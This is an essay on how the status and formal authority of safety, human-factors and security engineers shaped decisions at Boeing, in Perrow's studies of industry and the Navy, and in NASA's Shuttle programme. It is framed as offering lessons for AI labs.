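# The status of safety engineers and design engineers in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, and its lessons for AI labs

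## What safety, security and design engineers do, and how status is judged

Companies that build aircraft, run nuclear reactors or operate large computer networks usually divide their technical work between people who create a system and people who check that it is safe or secure. A design engineer creates the product and is mainly responsible for its performance, cost and schedule. A safety engineer looks for hazards in a system that others design or run, and works out how to control them. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) describes a hazard as a state of the system that can lead to a loss. For example, a leak from a chemical plant is a hazard, and whether it leads to a loss, such as deaths downwind, also depends on the weather and who is there. In computer security, the senior checker is the security chief, usually called the chief information security officer (CISO), who is responsible for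 protecting the organisation's systems and data. AI labs, the companies that develop frontier AI models, also employ checkers.

Some organisations treat the people who check others' work as an overhead, while others treat them as an elite. Explaining why requires distinguishing status from formal authority, since a person can have a lot of one and little of the other. Status is the respect and influence a group has among its colleagues. Formal authority is the powers a job carries on paper, such as approving a design or halting work.

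### One decision on the Boeing 737 MAX

An angle-of-attack (AOA) sensor measures the angle at which a wing meets the air. The 737 MAX has two, and its AOA Disagree alert should tell the pilots when the two readings differ. Boeing included the alert on every aircraft. It also sold an optional dial, the AOA Indicator, which shows the raw reading. Fewer than 20 per cent of the aircraft it delivered before the first MAX crash had the dial.

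The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* traces how the alert came to work only on aircraft with the dial. Boeing wrote the specification and a supplier, Rockwell Collins, wrote the software. In June 2014 reviewers at Collins asked Boeing whether the alert should depend on the dial, because the requirements did not say. Boeing answered in November that it should not. In May 2015 Boeing reported a separate fault in a flag that warns of invalid sensor data, and Collins's repair made the alert depend on the dial again. Boeing accepted the repair after tests showed that the flag now worked. Apparently nobody at Boeing noticed the side effect until August 2017, three months after airlines had begun flying the aircraft.

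An internal Boeing review then concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety and that the fix could wait for a software update due in 2020, and a designee agreed. Designees are company employees or consultants who make approval findings on behalf of the aviation regulator, here the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). One Boeing employee wrote in October 2017 that pilots needed a bulletin about what they might be missing. A colleague suggested a lesser kind of notice, but Boeing sent neither. By October 2018, when a Lion Air MAX crashed and killed 189 people, Boeing had knowingly delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert.

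Engineers at Boeing and Collins proposed the design, and Collins's reviewers, Boeing's testers and the designee checked it. Boeing officials decided to wait, and the company maintains that its senior leadership did not know. An extra software release in 2017 would presumably have taken Boeing money and time. Waiting left pilots with a manual describing an alert that most of them did not have. The committee linked another Boeing decision more directly to money. In a passage quoted by Good Morning America, it concluded that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS, the flight-control software at the centre of both MAX crashes, as safety-critical in order to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and more pilot training.

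The committee reconstructed the history of the alert after the crashes, largely from Boeing's own narrative and a letter from Collins's attorney, and each company had reason to blame the other. The dates are probably sound, but the designee's reasons for concurring are less certain. The designee may have deferred to an employer, or may have honestly agreed, since both Boeing and the FAA held that the alert was not critical to safety. Indonesian investigators concluded that its absence had reduced the Lion Air crew's awareness of their situation.

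### Who advises and who decides

Large organisations distinguish line managers, who give orders and answer for output, from staff, who advise them. Perrow's *The short and glorious history of organizational theory* (1973) lists a clear separation of the two among the principles of the older, "mechanical" school of management thought. Safety engineers are usually staff. They solve problems with their knowledge, but they "lack the legitimacy of rank", as the researcher Thibault Daudigeos put it (quoted in Safety and Health Innovation Network, *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals*, 2026).

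In US military procurement, the division between engineers who assess risks and managers who accept them is unusually clear. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* lists eight steps, in which engineers identify hazards, assess the risks, find ways to reduce them and verify the result. Managers, not safety engineers, take the seventh step, which is to accept whatever risk remains. Under a 2013 rule, quoted in a briefing on the site of the defence industry association NDIA (2014), the programme manager accepts medium and low risks, an executive above the programme accepts serious ones, and the top acquisition executive of the service accepts high ones. According to AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, the military's safety standard also requires a representative of the users to formally concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

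Other arrangements strengthen the checker's position. Sign-off authority means that a design, release or operation may not go ahead until a named person approves it. In the United States, a Professional Engineer licence allows experienced engineers to sign off on projects, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Health and Safety Engineers*, though nobody needs one to start work as a safety engineer. Some organisations also appoint a technical authority, a senior engineer outside project management who owns the technical requirements and decides on exceptions to them. Independence means that the people whose work is under review do not control the checker's budget, schedule or career. Boeing's designee had the authority to make findings for the FAA but lacked independence, because Boeing paid the designee's salary. Regulator backing means that a public body can demand the role, inspect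 its work or punish interference with it.

Management can easily see a safety department as a cost centre, a unit that spends money without earning any, because its output is accidents that do not happen. Leveson disputes the idea that safety competes with production, citing an early study of 20 US industries which found that production rose as safety rose. Well-run factories may simply have been better at both. But even if she is right, the benefit tends to appear in the production department's figures, so the safety department still looks like an expense.

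### The same veto in two firms

Suppose two firms that make train brakes both require a safety engineer to sign each design before it goes into production. At the first firm, the safety engineer is Ruth, who designed the previous generation of brakes. Designers bring her sketches before they have settled on a concept, because they would rather hear about a problem while it is easy to fix. She has not refused to sign a design in three years. At the second firm, Martin gets finished drawings on a Thursday for release on Monday. When he refused to sign one four years ago, the project manager went to a vice-president, who found a deputy to sign instead. Martin's next appraisal called him inflexible, and he has not refused since.

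An auditor who compared the rulebooks or counted refusals would find no difference between Ruth and Martin. But Ruth doesn't use her veto because she gets her way before it comes up, while Martin has learned not to use his.

Research suggests that citing a rule is a weak way for safety staff to persuade managers. In studies of Australian workplace safety staff, reviewed by the Safety and Health Innovation Network, managers rated reasoned argument as the most effective approach and appeals to regulations among the least effective. The safety staff also thought poorly of appeals to regulations but kept making them. These are perceptions, and managers may be reluctant to admit that a regulation persuaded them.

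### The signs of status

Pay is the easiest sign of status to measure. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median US health and safety engineer earned $109,660 in May 2024, slightly more than the $106,070 median for all engineers. That doesn't suggest low status, but the category is broad. WorldatWork's *Health and Safety Engineers, Except Mining Safety Engineers and Inspectors* groups industrial hygienists and loss-control consultants with system safety engineers. The figures also don't compare safety engineers with designers at the same employer. Workplace safety specialists and technicians, whom the Bureau counts separately, earned a median of $78,900. Employers may also pay extra because a job is disagreeable, so higher pay doesn't necessarily indicate higher status.

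Promotion is probably a better indicator of status, especially whether people can move from safety into running the business. The Safety and Health Innovation Network notes that safety staff in Australia are rarely executives or directors, and that the most senior of them rarely report to the chief executive.

Status can also be judged by the reporting line. In a French survey in the same review, 44 per cent of workplace safety professionals said they were excluded from management committee meetings. One US construction study found higher average accident rates on projects where the safety professional reported to the site manager than on those where they reported to a senior safety manager or head office. This is only one study, and firms that care about safety may choose the second arrangement and have fewer accidents for other reasons. A reporting line also shows only who is entitled to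 speak to whom. A checker who reports to head office may have influence with the chief executive, or may be so far from the work that their advice arrives after the decision has been made.

Control of a budget matters because it lets a checker commission a test without asking the project for money. The size of the budget can mislead, though. Safety researchers distinguish "safety work", which is what an organisation does in the name of safety, from "the safety of work", which is the prevention of harm. A department can spend heavily on safety work without preventing much harm, and a large budget for audits and forms may only mean that the company fears prosecution.

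One sign of a job's status is who applies for it, though outsiders rarely see this. If strong designers ask to move into safety, the work has prestige. Entry into workplace safety is easy in many countries, and Walters (2024), in *Professions, power and paradox in occupational safety and health*, reports that fewer than 20 per cent of members of the American Society of Safety Engineers were qualified engineers. But good people also apply for low-status jobs, sometimes out of a sense of mission. Australian safety professionals in one interview study described their work as a calling.

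Whether objections change decisions comes closest to what status means, but it is also the hardest to observe. Inquiries mostly follow disasters and cover objections that someone wrote down and someone else rejected. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) relays one such finding, that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's behest. A checker like Ruth leaves hardly any such record. Some objections also fail because they are wrong, and technical and social influences are hard to separate even in one person's work. *On the Social Psychology of the Safety Factor* (1972), a close study of one practising mechanical engineer, found that personality and social circumstances strongly shaped his design choices.

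### Occupations that the literature mixes

"Safety staff" can mean any of several occupations, and a finding about one need not hold for another.

System safety engineers analyse a product or system while others are designing it, and try to remove hazards from the design. Workplace safety professionals try to prevent injuries to employees on the job, largely through training, procedures and protective equipment. Leveson describes these as two fields with separate degrees, certificates, regulators and departments, and almost no contact for at least 70 years. She helped investigate the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon blowout, and says that mixing the two fields under one management was a major factor in both accidents. The distinction matters for the evidence on status because most of the surveys and interviews cover workplace safety staff. Design decisions often go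 ahead without these staff, whereas a system safety engineer's job is to take part in them.

Even within workplace safety, some jobs come with more professional independence than others. Company doctors depend on an employer's salary as much as general safety advisers do, but Walters points out that doctors are entitled, often by law, to independent professional judgement. He finds little sign that law or professional bodies protect general safety advisers in the same way.

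Quality assurance staff check that a product conforms to its specification. A product that conforms can still be dangerous if the specification is bad. Conversely, Boeing judged the absence of the alert harmless, but the FAA's acting administrator later pointed out that the alert was part of the approved design and so had to work on every aircraft. Quality assurance staff would have had grounds to object whatever the safety review concluded.

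Human factors engineers apply psychology to the design of cockpits and control rooms to make errors less likely. Licensed operators, such as those in a reactor control room, run the plant themselves. They are line staff, and each holds a personal licence that the regulator can take away. Unlike the other groups, security staff face attackers who look for whatever the defenders missed and adapt when they fix it. Like a safety department, a security team may struggle to show what it has prevented, even if it has stopped every attack so far.

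### How the jobs grew apart

Leveson's history is useful in outline, though she wrote it to rebut the psychologist Erik Hollnagel and recommend the tradition she works in, and she admits to limited experience of workplace safety. Until about 1930, machine safety and worker safety were largely one subject. After US compensation laws made employers pay for injuries regardless of fault, employers began trying to prevent them. In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, published a book claiming that people cause far more accidents than unsafe conditions do. Opponents of costly engineering changes took up his claim. Workplace safety came to focus on workers' behaviour, while engineers remained responsible for product safety.

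Aviation and nuclear power then took different approaches to safety, partly for physical reasons. An aircraft in flight has no safe state, so its designers rely on redundancy, generous margins and slow change, and on regulators and near-miss reports to reveal what they overlook. Operators can shut a reactor down, so nuclear engineers built successive barriers and shutdown systems, an approach known as defence in depth. They also had to convince regulators and the public before they had much operating experience, so they came to rely on calculated probabilities of an accident.

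Military missiles produced a third tradition. On the first US intercontinental missiles, every designer and manager was responsible for safety, but it was nobody's specific job. Within 18 months of the Atlas F fleet entering service, four of its 71 missiles had blown up in their silos. Repairs would have cost so much that the Air Force retired the weapon early. In 1966 the Department of Defense began to require a system safety programme on every development contract, so project managers could no longer simply leave out safety specialists.

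Much of the evidence used to describe aviation actually comes from spaceflight, especially from inquiries into NASA's safety organisation after the loss of two space shuttles. NASA flew a handful of vehicles itself, without an outside regulator to certify them, whereas an airliner manufacturer sells hundreds of aircraft and needs the regulator's approval before delivering any. NASA's safety engineers also differed from those in aviation, and their work changed so much that one from the 1980s may have had little in common with one from the 2010s. NASA's safety effort dealt mainly with workplace safety until a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, after which the agency borrowed methods from the missile programmes. After the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, it hired safety engineers from nuclear power, whose probabilistic methods replaced much of what the agency had used before.

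## The view that top management's rewards decide who has status

In *Organizational Context of Human Factors*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, the sociologist Charles Perrow (1982) tried to explain why the designers of complicated machinery so often ignored the human factors engineers whose job was to advise them. He argued that neither group of engineers was to blame, because designers do what their superiors reward, and many superiors had little reason to reward equipment that was easy to operate. Human factors engineers were therefore offering something that nobody above them much wanted, so their colleagues had little regard for them.

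Human factors engineers differ slightly from safety engineers, because some of the changes they ask for make work easier without preventing accidents. But like safety staff, they advise on products that other people design, and in 1982 they could rarely insist that their advice be followed. There were also few of them, considerably fewer than 10,000 in the United States by Perrow's guess.

### Who pays for a bad design

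Some of the worst designs would have cost very little to avoid. In nuclear control rooms and naval engine rooms, identical subsystems stood side by side with different panel layouts, similar dials had different scales, and key safety devices were almost out of reach. Perrow put little weight on the explanation that designers knew nothing about human factors or despised it, because top management could have told them about the subject, required them to apply it and made their careers depend on it. He thought an explanation had to show why management had not bothered.

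His answer was that bad design mostly hurts people who have no say in it. Operators use the equipment every day, while the designer will probably never find out how it worked. Executives hear little about the problems, perhaps after they have awarded the next contract, and everyone else dismisses the operators' complaints as self-serving. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and here it takes the form of fatigue, boredom and accidents among the operators.

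Even a well-known defect may not trouble the people who write the specifications. Equipment usually arrives years after they specify it, and naval officers in design and procurement changed jobs every two or three years. Utilities that ordered nuclear reactors often had no in-house technical experts. Speed and power are also easier to sell than easy maintenance. In one Air Force fighter programme that Perrow cites, the ground crews were held responsible for aircraft that were unfit to fly, but nobody was for the cost overruns.

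Airlines are an exception because they can buy from another manufacturer, independent investigators examine crashes, and courts hear lawsuits. McDonnell Douglas suffered for a DC-10 cargo door that could look safely shut when it was not, and that then blew open as the aircraft climbed. So the theory predicts that executives will care about operators where a bad design is likely to hurt the executives themselves. But this weakens the claim that top management decides who has status, because customers, courts and investigators then decide what top management wants.

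### Design logic and operating logic

Perrow thought that company rewards and engineering schools taught designers a particular idea of a good design, which he called design logic. The people who run and maintain the equipment need different things from it, and he used the term operating logic for their idea of a good design.

| Design logic favours | Operating logic favours |
|---|---|
| A clean design | Easy maintenance |
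| New designs and the latest equipment | Proven designs and familiar equipment |
| Compactness | Easy access to controls and information |
| Work that can go to subcontractors | Subsystems that are compatible with each other |
| Off-the-shelf gauges and controls | Controls that are legible and easy to tell apart |
| A single-purpose source for each reading | Several ways to confirm a reading |
| Information about each subsystem | Information about the whole system |

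Using the same gauge throughout a control room is cheap and looks tidy, but it makes the gauges easy to confuse. On one flight to the moon, ground controllers gave the crew potentially disastrous wrong readings three times because three identical clocks stood close together. Information about a single subsystem is also easier to provide than information about the whole system, since the designer does not have to coordinate with whoever designed the rest. Designers can make these choices without being careless, out of what Perrow calls "innocent self-interest".

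The contrast is useful, but he cites no study for it. The two columns are also less opposed than they look, because new equipment is sometimes easier to run than old equipment. He admits that design logic is not entirely consistent, since its goals include both the latest equipment and low capital cost.

### The radio knobs on the Boeing 767

Human factors engineers were badly placed to argue for operating logic. A small group has little influence unless executives consider its work critical, and it has few contacts elsewhere in the company who can warn it of a policy change or help it find allies. Perrow thought that discretionary resources, such as supplementary funds and temporary staff, often bring more influence than a larger fixed budget. Design engineers had both discretionary resources and a large fixed budget, which human factors engineers lacked.

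Human factors engineers also had trouble persuading designers because much of what they knew came from examples and common sense, while the designers trusted measurements. Staff at Boeing told Perrow about a navigation radio for the new 767 airliner that had nearly reached its final form with knobs that were very hard to turn. A human factors engineer pointed this out and added that other knobs in the cockpit were easier to turn, but the designers were not persuaded. The engineer then tested the knobs and showed that only the stronger half of men and the strongest quarter of women could turn them. The designers rejected that too. They agreed that there was a problem only after the engineer measured the force needed to turn the knobs on Boeing's 747, 737 and 727 and gave a formal presentation showing that the new ones were significantly stiffer. By then Boeing had ordered the equipment, and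 people there informally put the cost of the mistake at about half a million dollars.

Perrow concludes that numbers persuaded the designers where common sense had failed. But the strength test had also produced numbers, and those didn't persuade them. The figures that did compared the knobs with ones that Boeing's own engineers had already accepted, so precedent may have mattered as much as measurement. With half a million dollars at stake, the designers also had a financial reason to ask for more evidence. Still, anyone could have checked the claim by turning the knob, so it is surprising how much work it took to convince them.

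### Eight specialists for a fleet

No human factors engineers took part when the Navy designed a new steam propulsion plant for about 100 carriers, frigates, cruisers and destroyers. The plant raised the steam pressure from about 600 to 1,200 pounds per square inch. Six people, spread over several decks, ran it with hundreds of gauges, even more valves and 67 sets of procedures. They wore ear protection and communicated largely by loudspeaker, so one of them had to serve as a messenger. Some valves had the wrong labels, and others were behind hot pipes or under heavy deck plates. In five years the ships had 37 serious boiler explosions, which caused a few serious injuries but no deaths.

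Perrow gives no accident figures for the older plants, so we cannot tell from his account how many of the explosions came from the layout and how many from the higher pressure or inexperienced crews. On one carrier, the entire boiler crew turned over within 15 months, and new sailors learned mainly by following someone around. A better layout might have helped the new sailors more than veterans, but this is a guess.

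Bad publicity and a harsh independent review then gave the Navy's human factors group an opportunity. An admiral agreed to recommend that contractors and naval designers consider using the group on the next fleet of ships. The programme was worth several billion dollars, and the group had eight people to assign to it.

At Boeing, a sizeable human factors team worked with the flight deck designers from the start of the 757 and 767 programmes. Some came from Boeing's basic research programme and others from university psychology departments. They searched pilots' incident reports for problems with equipment and workload, consulted pilots from Boeing and United Airlines, and checked that one engineer's side of the cockpit fitted with another's. Even so, two parts of the team nearly ordered different colour systems for the cockpit screens, and the stiff radio knobs ended up in the cockpit despite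 the team's early advice. Perrow judged that the team influenced the designers considerably, though he relied on what people at Boeing told him.

### Why powerful operators help their advocates

Managers and designers tended to see human factors engineers as defenders of operators, whom everyone blamed for accidents. If investigators found no broken part, they concluded that the operator must have made a mistake. Companies that believed their sophisticated new designs were less prone to failure than simple ones had another reason to blame the operator. Human factors engineers pointed instead to errors that the design had provoked, which Perrow compares to forced errors in tennis. But the more they defended operators, the more their colleagues associated them with people who made mistakes, whereas design engineers seemed to speak for top management.

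Airline pilots could resist being blamed for accidents because their union, the Air Line Pilots Association, had enough money to investigate every accident that officials attributed to pilot error. Perrow also cites the crash of an Air New Zealand DC-10 into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, after which a royal commission overturned an official finding against the pilots and blamed the airline. Operators of nuclear and chemical plants, like enlisted sailors, had poor pay, little formal training and low status, although some of them ran equipment that could do far more damage than an airliner. Perrow suspected that this difference was one reason aircraft companies seemed to respect human factors engineers more than most industries did. A designer who dismissed an engineer's complaint about a cockpit might then have to deal with the pilots, while nobody of comparable standing would complain about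 a reactor control room.

This is plausible, but pilots and reactor operators differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove it. An airline can choose another aircraft, while an electric utility can hardly replace a finished reactor. Plane crashes also make the news. Prestige alone does not seem to be enough, judging by test pilots. Perrow, following the writer Tom Wolfe, observes that they tend to blame the pilot when they hear of a crash, because they need to believe they could have got out of it themselves. If so, airline pilots helped their advocates more through a union ready to dispute the official account than through their prestige.

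### Remedies

Perrow thought the low status of human factors engineers came from the organisation, so he expected executives to be able to change it. He had little faith in written orders, which he thought mainly give managers legal support if they later want to discipline someone. He preferred signals that would change what designers took for granted. He suggested that executives learn the names of important human factors engineers, mention them in conversation and have the engineers work near designers. He also suggested inviting one to meetings about specifications, even if she says nothing, and circulating reports of the group's contributions.

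The most substantial of these proposals is to send promising designers to the human factors group for a tour of duty, and to tell everyone that the tour is essential to their training. That would change who does the work as well as how others see it. But if the designers who went on a tour then missed promotions, their colleagues would conclude that the company didn't value the work.

More directly, management can require suppliers by contract to certify that they considered human factors and to explain how. It can also require a human factors engineer's signature on relevant designs. Perrow expected resistance and evasion for the three or four years it would take to convince designers and suppliers that management was serious. He also wanted operators to take part in design reviews, designers to spend some time running their own equipment, and a short anonymous questionnaire to accompany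 each machine so that its users could report problems. These measures would make the people responsible for a bad design bear some of its consequences, without requiring anyone to respect human factors engineers more.

The specialists should work in groups of about five to nine, large enough to have a group identity, with close links to accounting and production as well as design. This is hard to combine with seating them among the designers, and a company with only eight specialists for a whole fleet could not do both.

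### How well the argument has held up

Perrow wrote that "most of this is conjecture" about his account of how management goals and rewards shape designers' work, and he knew of no systematic evidence or even good case studies. He also concentrated on organisations that seemed to neglect human factors, which helps in finding examples but does not test the theory well.

Boeing's later history partly tests Perrow's theory. An expert panel that reviewed the company for the FAA described its human factors work in the days of the 757 and 767 as the "gold standard", with specialists, pilots and engineers working closely together in the Seattle area. The panel reported in 2024 that the specialists' influence had since eroded, and blamed reorganisation, decentralisation, downsizing and the relocation of the company's headquarters. Management made all these decisions, as Perrow's theory would predict,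 and they suggest that physical closeness mattered. But the panel did not say that Boeing had changed what it rewarded. It also relied on a 1983 article by Perrow for its account of the early years, so the two sources are not independent on that period.

The panel looked at executives' bonuses at Boeing, where product safety accounted for about 4 per cent of the annual incentive award for 2022. Anyone who believes that rewards decide what engineers care about would consider that a weak signal. But Boeing also made safety training a condition of its long-term incentives, and a bonus formula for executives is little evidence of how designers get promoted. The views of Boeing's pilots did not reach the highest-level meetings directly or consistently, and some people the panel interviewed thought that whether pilots were heard depended on who held the executive posts.

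Boeing told the panel that it was rebuilding its human factors expertise. The panel recommended making human factors a high-priority technical discipline, and one member urged the Senate Commerce Committee to support a formal, stand-alone human factors discipline at Boeing and similar companies. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). A formal discipline would depend less on whether executives know the specialists' names, but executives could still reorganise it.

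A survey of Danish engineers gives more direct evidence about rewards. Broberg (2005), in *Don't Engineers Care About Occupational Health and Safety?*, surveyed 680 engineers at 20 companies and public bodies and received 441 replies. He asked them to rate, from one to five, how much weight they gave to various criteria and how much they thought management gave. The engineers put other people's working conditions last, at 2.9 to 3.5 depending on the industry. They thought management also put them last, at 2.8 to 3.4, compared with 3.8 to 4.3 for profitability. Engineers who had studied the subject at engineering school rated it no higher than the other engineers did, which is evidence against the idea that designers neglect it out of ignorance.

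Yet the engineers themselves gave ignorance as one explanation. Asked for the three main obstacles, 44 per cent chose lack of time and 44 per cent lack of knowledge, while only 17 per cent said management did not appreciate such work. Just 5 per cent wanted it to count in the reward system. This does not refute Perrow, because people rarely ask their employer to judge them on one more thing, and management largely decides what engineers have time for. Broberg suspects that lack of time may partly be an excuse. The match between the two sets of ratings isn't decisive either, since engineers may assume their bosses share their priorities, and about half of the respondents were managers themselves. The survey also covered working conditions broadly, in organisations with few or no ergonomists.

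In the same study, Broberg found that engineers in medium-sized firms were cut off from the people affected by their designs even when they worked nearby, which casts doubt on the hope of raising status by moving desks. Firms that had written working conditions into their quality or environmental management systems also did no better on the engineers' ratings, which supports Perrow's low opinion of written orders.

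Other researchers suggest that specialists can do more to gain influence themselves. For *A participant-observer study of ergonomics in engineering design*, Burns and Vicente (2000) spent four months observing the design of a nuclear control room. Ergonomists and designers there had to negotiate constraints that came from many sources and kept changing. The most comfortable or convenient solution for the operator was not always best for the whole design, and ergonomists could improve their proposals by understanding what the other designers were trying to achieve. On this account, a designer may reject an ergonomist's advice for a good reason unrelated to status. Berlin, Medbo and colleagues, in *Avenues of entry*, compared ergonomists with industrial engineers, who plan and improve production. Both did well when they presented improvements as business benefits. But companies still often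 trusted the industrial engineers to act on their own, while the ergonomists depended more on finding someone responsible for the problem.

Pinder (2015), in *Barriers to the application of Ergonomics/Human Factors in engineering design*, reviewed 45 papers for Britain's workplace safety regulator, though several turned out not to address the question. He concluded that financial and commercial factors were the most important barriers. For example, a company that enters a market late and competes on price spends less on specialist knowledge of any kind. Managers' commitment mattered too. But drawing on a study from 2000, he reports that senior managers' support could disappear when people or products changed, and that only regulation and the high profitability of particular products had permanent effects.

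That is a serious problem for remedies that rely on executives' attention, since the executives will eventually leave. It is less of a problem for Perrow's diagnosis, because he held whoever ordered the equipment ultimately responsible for the neglect. Military buyers have since acted on that idea. According to Pinder, their programmes for building human factors into procurement have had some success because a few large organisations do most of the buying and can insist that suppliers meet their specifications. In smaller industries with many customers, each buyer may assume that the manufacturer has dealt with human factors, and sometimes neither has the expertise to notice that they were overlooked.

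## The view that status comes from independent power to stop the work

Executives who value safety staff eventually leave, so another remedy is to give the staff powers that do not depend on anyone's goodwill. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) made a detailed case for this. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts, after a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had hit a wing during launch. The report blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam. The Shuttle programme was responsible for cost and schedule, but it also controlled its own technical requirements, decided when to waive them, and paid most of the people who checked its safety.

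The Board argued, roughly, that safety staff who depend on a programme's budget can do only as much analysis as the programme will pay for, that without their own analysis they lose arguments to engineers who have more data, and that managers have little reason to win them over if they cannot delay a launch. The Board documented the weakness of NASA's safety staff much better than their low status. It wrote that NASA had eliminated safety posts and that careers in safety had "lost organizational prestige". The same sentence mentioned the programme's freedom to decide how much oversight it needed, but the Board did not say which had caused which. Its chapter on the organisational causes gave no figures on the pay or promotion of safety staff.

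### Safety offices that sold their services

NASA's safety staff had formal authority that, like Martin's at the brake company, was hard to use. Officials told the Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, and the headquarters safety office signed a certificate of readiness before each launch. Yet the safety staff who attended meetings about the foam strike during Columbia's flight were largely silent.

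Money was part of the reason, because programmes bought safety work from the safety office at each NASA centre, and those with smaller budgets bought less. The Shuttle programme manager was responsible for the Shuttle's overall safety but had a safety staff of one. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld add in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* that at times one system safety engineer supported an entire centre. At Johnson Space Center, one division chief represented the centre, the programme and headquarters at different points in the safety process. He advised the programme manager on safety, then organised the review used to inform headquarters of any safety concerns before launch, so he had to give an independent opinion of his own work.

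Expertise was also scarce. Kiessling, Tippett and Shivers, two of whom worked at Marshall, examined the Alabama centre that managed the Shuttle's engines, boosters and fuel tank in *Improving Performance of the System Safety Function at Marshall Space Flight Center*. Its safety office had little deep knowledge of aerospace engineering, so it had to ask the centre's engineering directorate for help before taking a position on a difficult technical question. The project offices relied on the same directorate, so the safety office was getting its second opinion from people who had helped to form the first. A separate budget would not have changed that unless the office had spent it on engineers.

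A veto matters largely because it determines who bears the burden of proof. During Columbia's flight, a team of engineers studying the foam strike asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Managers refused, so the engineers had to show that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. Investigators of the Challenger accident 17 years earlier had likewise found that NASA required a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe. If a launch cannot go ahead without an independent signature, the programme has to prove that it is safe.

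But a signature would have helped only if the person signing had seen the danger, and there is little evidence that Columbia's safety staff disagreed with the managers. The Board argued that safety experts in a healthier organisation would have had the authority to test how well the wing's leading edge withstood an impact, as the Board did after the accident. They might have tested it, but they would also have had a great deal else to test. NASA tracked 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. Foam had been hitting the shuttles for 22 years and everyone had become used to it, so an independent office with a limited budget might well have tested the engines first.

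### From the Apollo fire to Columbia

The Board supported its argument with NASA's safety history, in which outsiders repeatedly asked for independence and the agency provided some of it. In the early 1960s the human spaceflight programme funded a headquarters office for reliability and quality, which had disappeared from the organisation charts by 1963. After the Apollo fire of 1967, Congress created an outside advisory panel and required separate safety offices at headquarters and at the spaceflight centres. NASA hired Jerome Lederer, the head of the Flight Safety Foundation, to set up a system safety programme. The new offices still got their money from the programmes they oversaw.

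Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld wonder whether NASA's engineers ever fully accepted the programme, because many employees had resented the outside scrutiny that followed the fire. They also describe the Apollo years as a time when people argued vigorously about risks and expected colleagues to speak up. That is hard to reconcile with a theory based on funding, as is the Board's account that NASA reputedly had the finest system safety engineering in the world even before Apollo, when the only safety-related office at headquarters depended on programme money. So engineers can take safety seriously without an independent safety budget, at least while the agency has plenty of money and a strong tradition of argument.

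Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, when hot gas escaped past a rubber seal in one of its boosters. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, called one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program". No system safety engineer had taken part in the teleconference with Morton-Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, the night before the launch. According to Kiessling and colleagues, the safety office at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had declared a launch constraint, a formal notice that a problem should hold up the launch. The notice had no effect because nobody from the safety organisation was there to insist on it.

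The Rogers Commission recommended an independent, adequately staffed safety office at headquarters, whose head would report to NASA's Administrator and have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created an office that July but, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), did not give it direct authority. The spaceflight centres kept their own safety organisations, which reported to the centre directors, and the programmes still funded them. The new office had a more senior head than before, but its connection to engineering was weaker because NASA also abolished the post of Chief Engineer, who had overseen safety since the Apollo fire.

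In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NASA had concentrated on making the headquarters safety office independent. The safety offices at the centres, where most of the checking took place, still got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to check. The auditors suggested that most of NASA's safety managers thought central funding would ensure their independence, but NASA did not adopt it.

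But some people within the agency were coming to believe that NASA had overreacted to Challenger and that its layers of inspections had become bloated and expensive. In 1995 a review team under Christopher Kraft, a former NASA flight director, described the Shuttle as a mature system, about as safe as current technology could make it. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld quote the team's recommendation that NASA "restructure and reduce" its safety, reliability and quality assurance work. The team dismissed those who expressed safety concerns as part of a "safety shield conspiracy". A senior review team would be unlikely to write that about people whose influence it respected.

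NASA then handed most Shuttle operations, including much of the safety work, to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. Its own staff moved from "oversight", which meant inspecting the work, to "insight", which meant following it through reviews and statistics. The programme cut mandatory inspection points by more than half. United Space Alliance delegated hazard analysis to Boeing, and from 2001 the programme no longer required Boeing to analyse the Shuttle as a whole. In 1996 the outside advisory panel saw no unacceptable new risk in the contract, but in 1999 a second team concluded that NASA's safety organisation was not independent enough. In 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation proposed that launches should need three "keys", held by NASA, the contractor and an independent safety body.

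This is strong evidence that NASA ignored advice, but weaker evidence that the advice would have worked, because NASA never fully followed it. The Shuttle programme also lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power in the decade before Columbia, which would have strained a safety office however NASA had funded it. And low regard for safety staff may have led to their loss of power, rather than the other way round, as the Board thought. Kraft's team considered safety staff too numerous and too obstructive, and the cuts followed.

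Prevented accidents are invisible under any funding rule, and Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld point out that delay makes this problem worse. An accident usually comes years after a cut in safety work, and until then the cut seems harmless.

### How the safety review panel changed hands

A safety body can also lose its independence without anyone deciding to remove it. In 1981 NASA set up a panel to examine new hazards on the Shuttle and judge whether engineers had dealt with them well enough for each case to be closed. The safety office was in charge of the panel, and at first all its members, including the chair, came from the safety organisations associated with the Shuttle.

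The Shuttle programme then asked for some of its people to advise the panel. After a few years the programme's representatives became members of the panel, and eventually they began to lead it. By 2000 the panel belonged to the programme office and a member of that office chaired it, although a NASA-wide rule required an independent chair. The programme's representatives outnumbered the safety engineers. Somebody proposed taking away the safety engineers' votes, but NASA dropped the idea after an uproar.

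The programme had also narrowed the panel's reviews to "out-of-family" problems, meaning those outside NASA's previous experience. Engineers had seen foam come off the tank many times and thought they understood it, so foam was "in-family" and the panel did not examine it.

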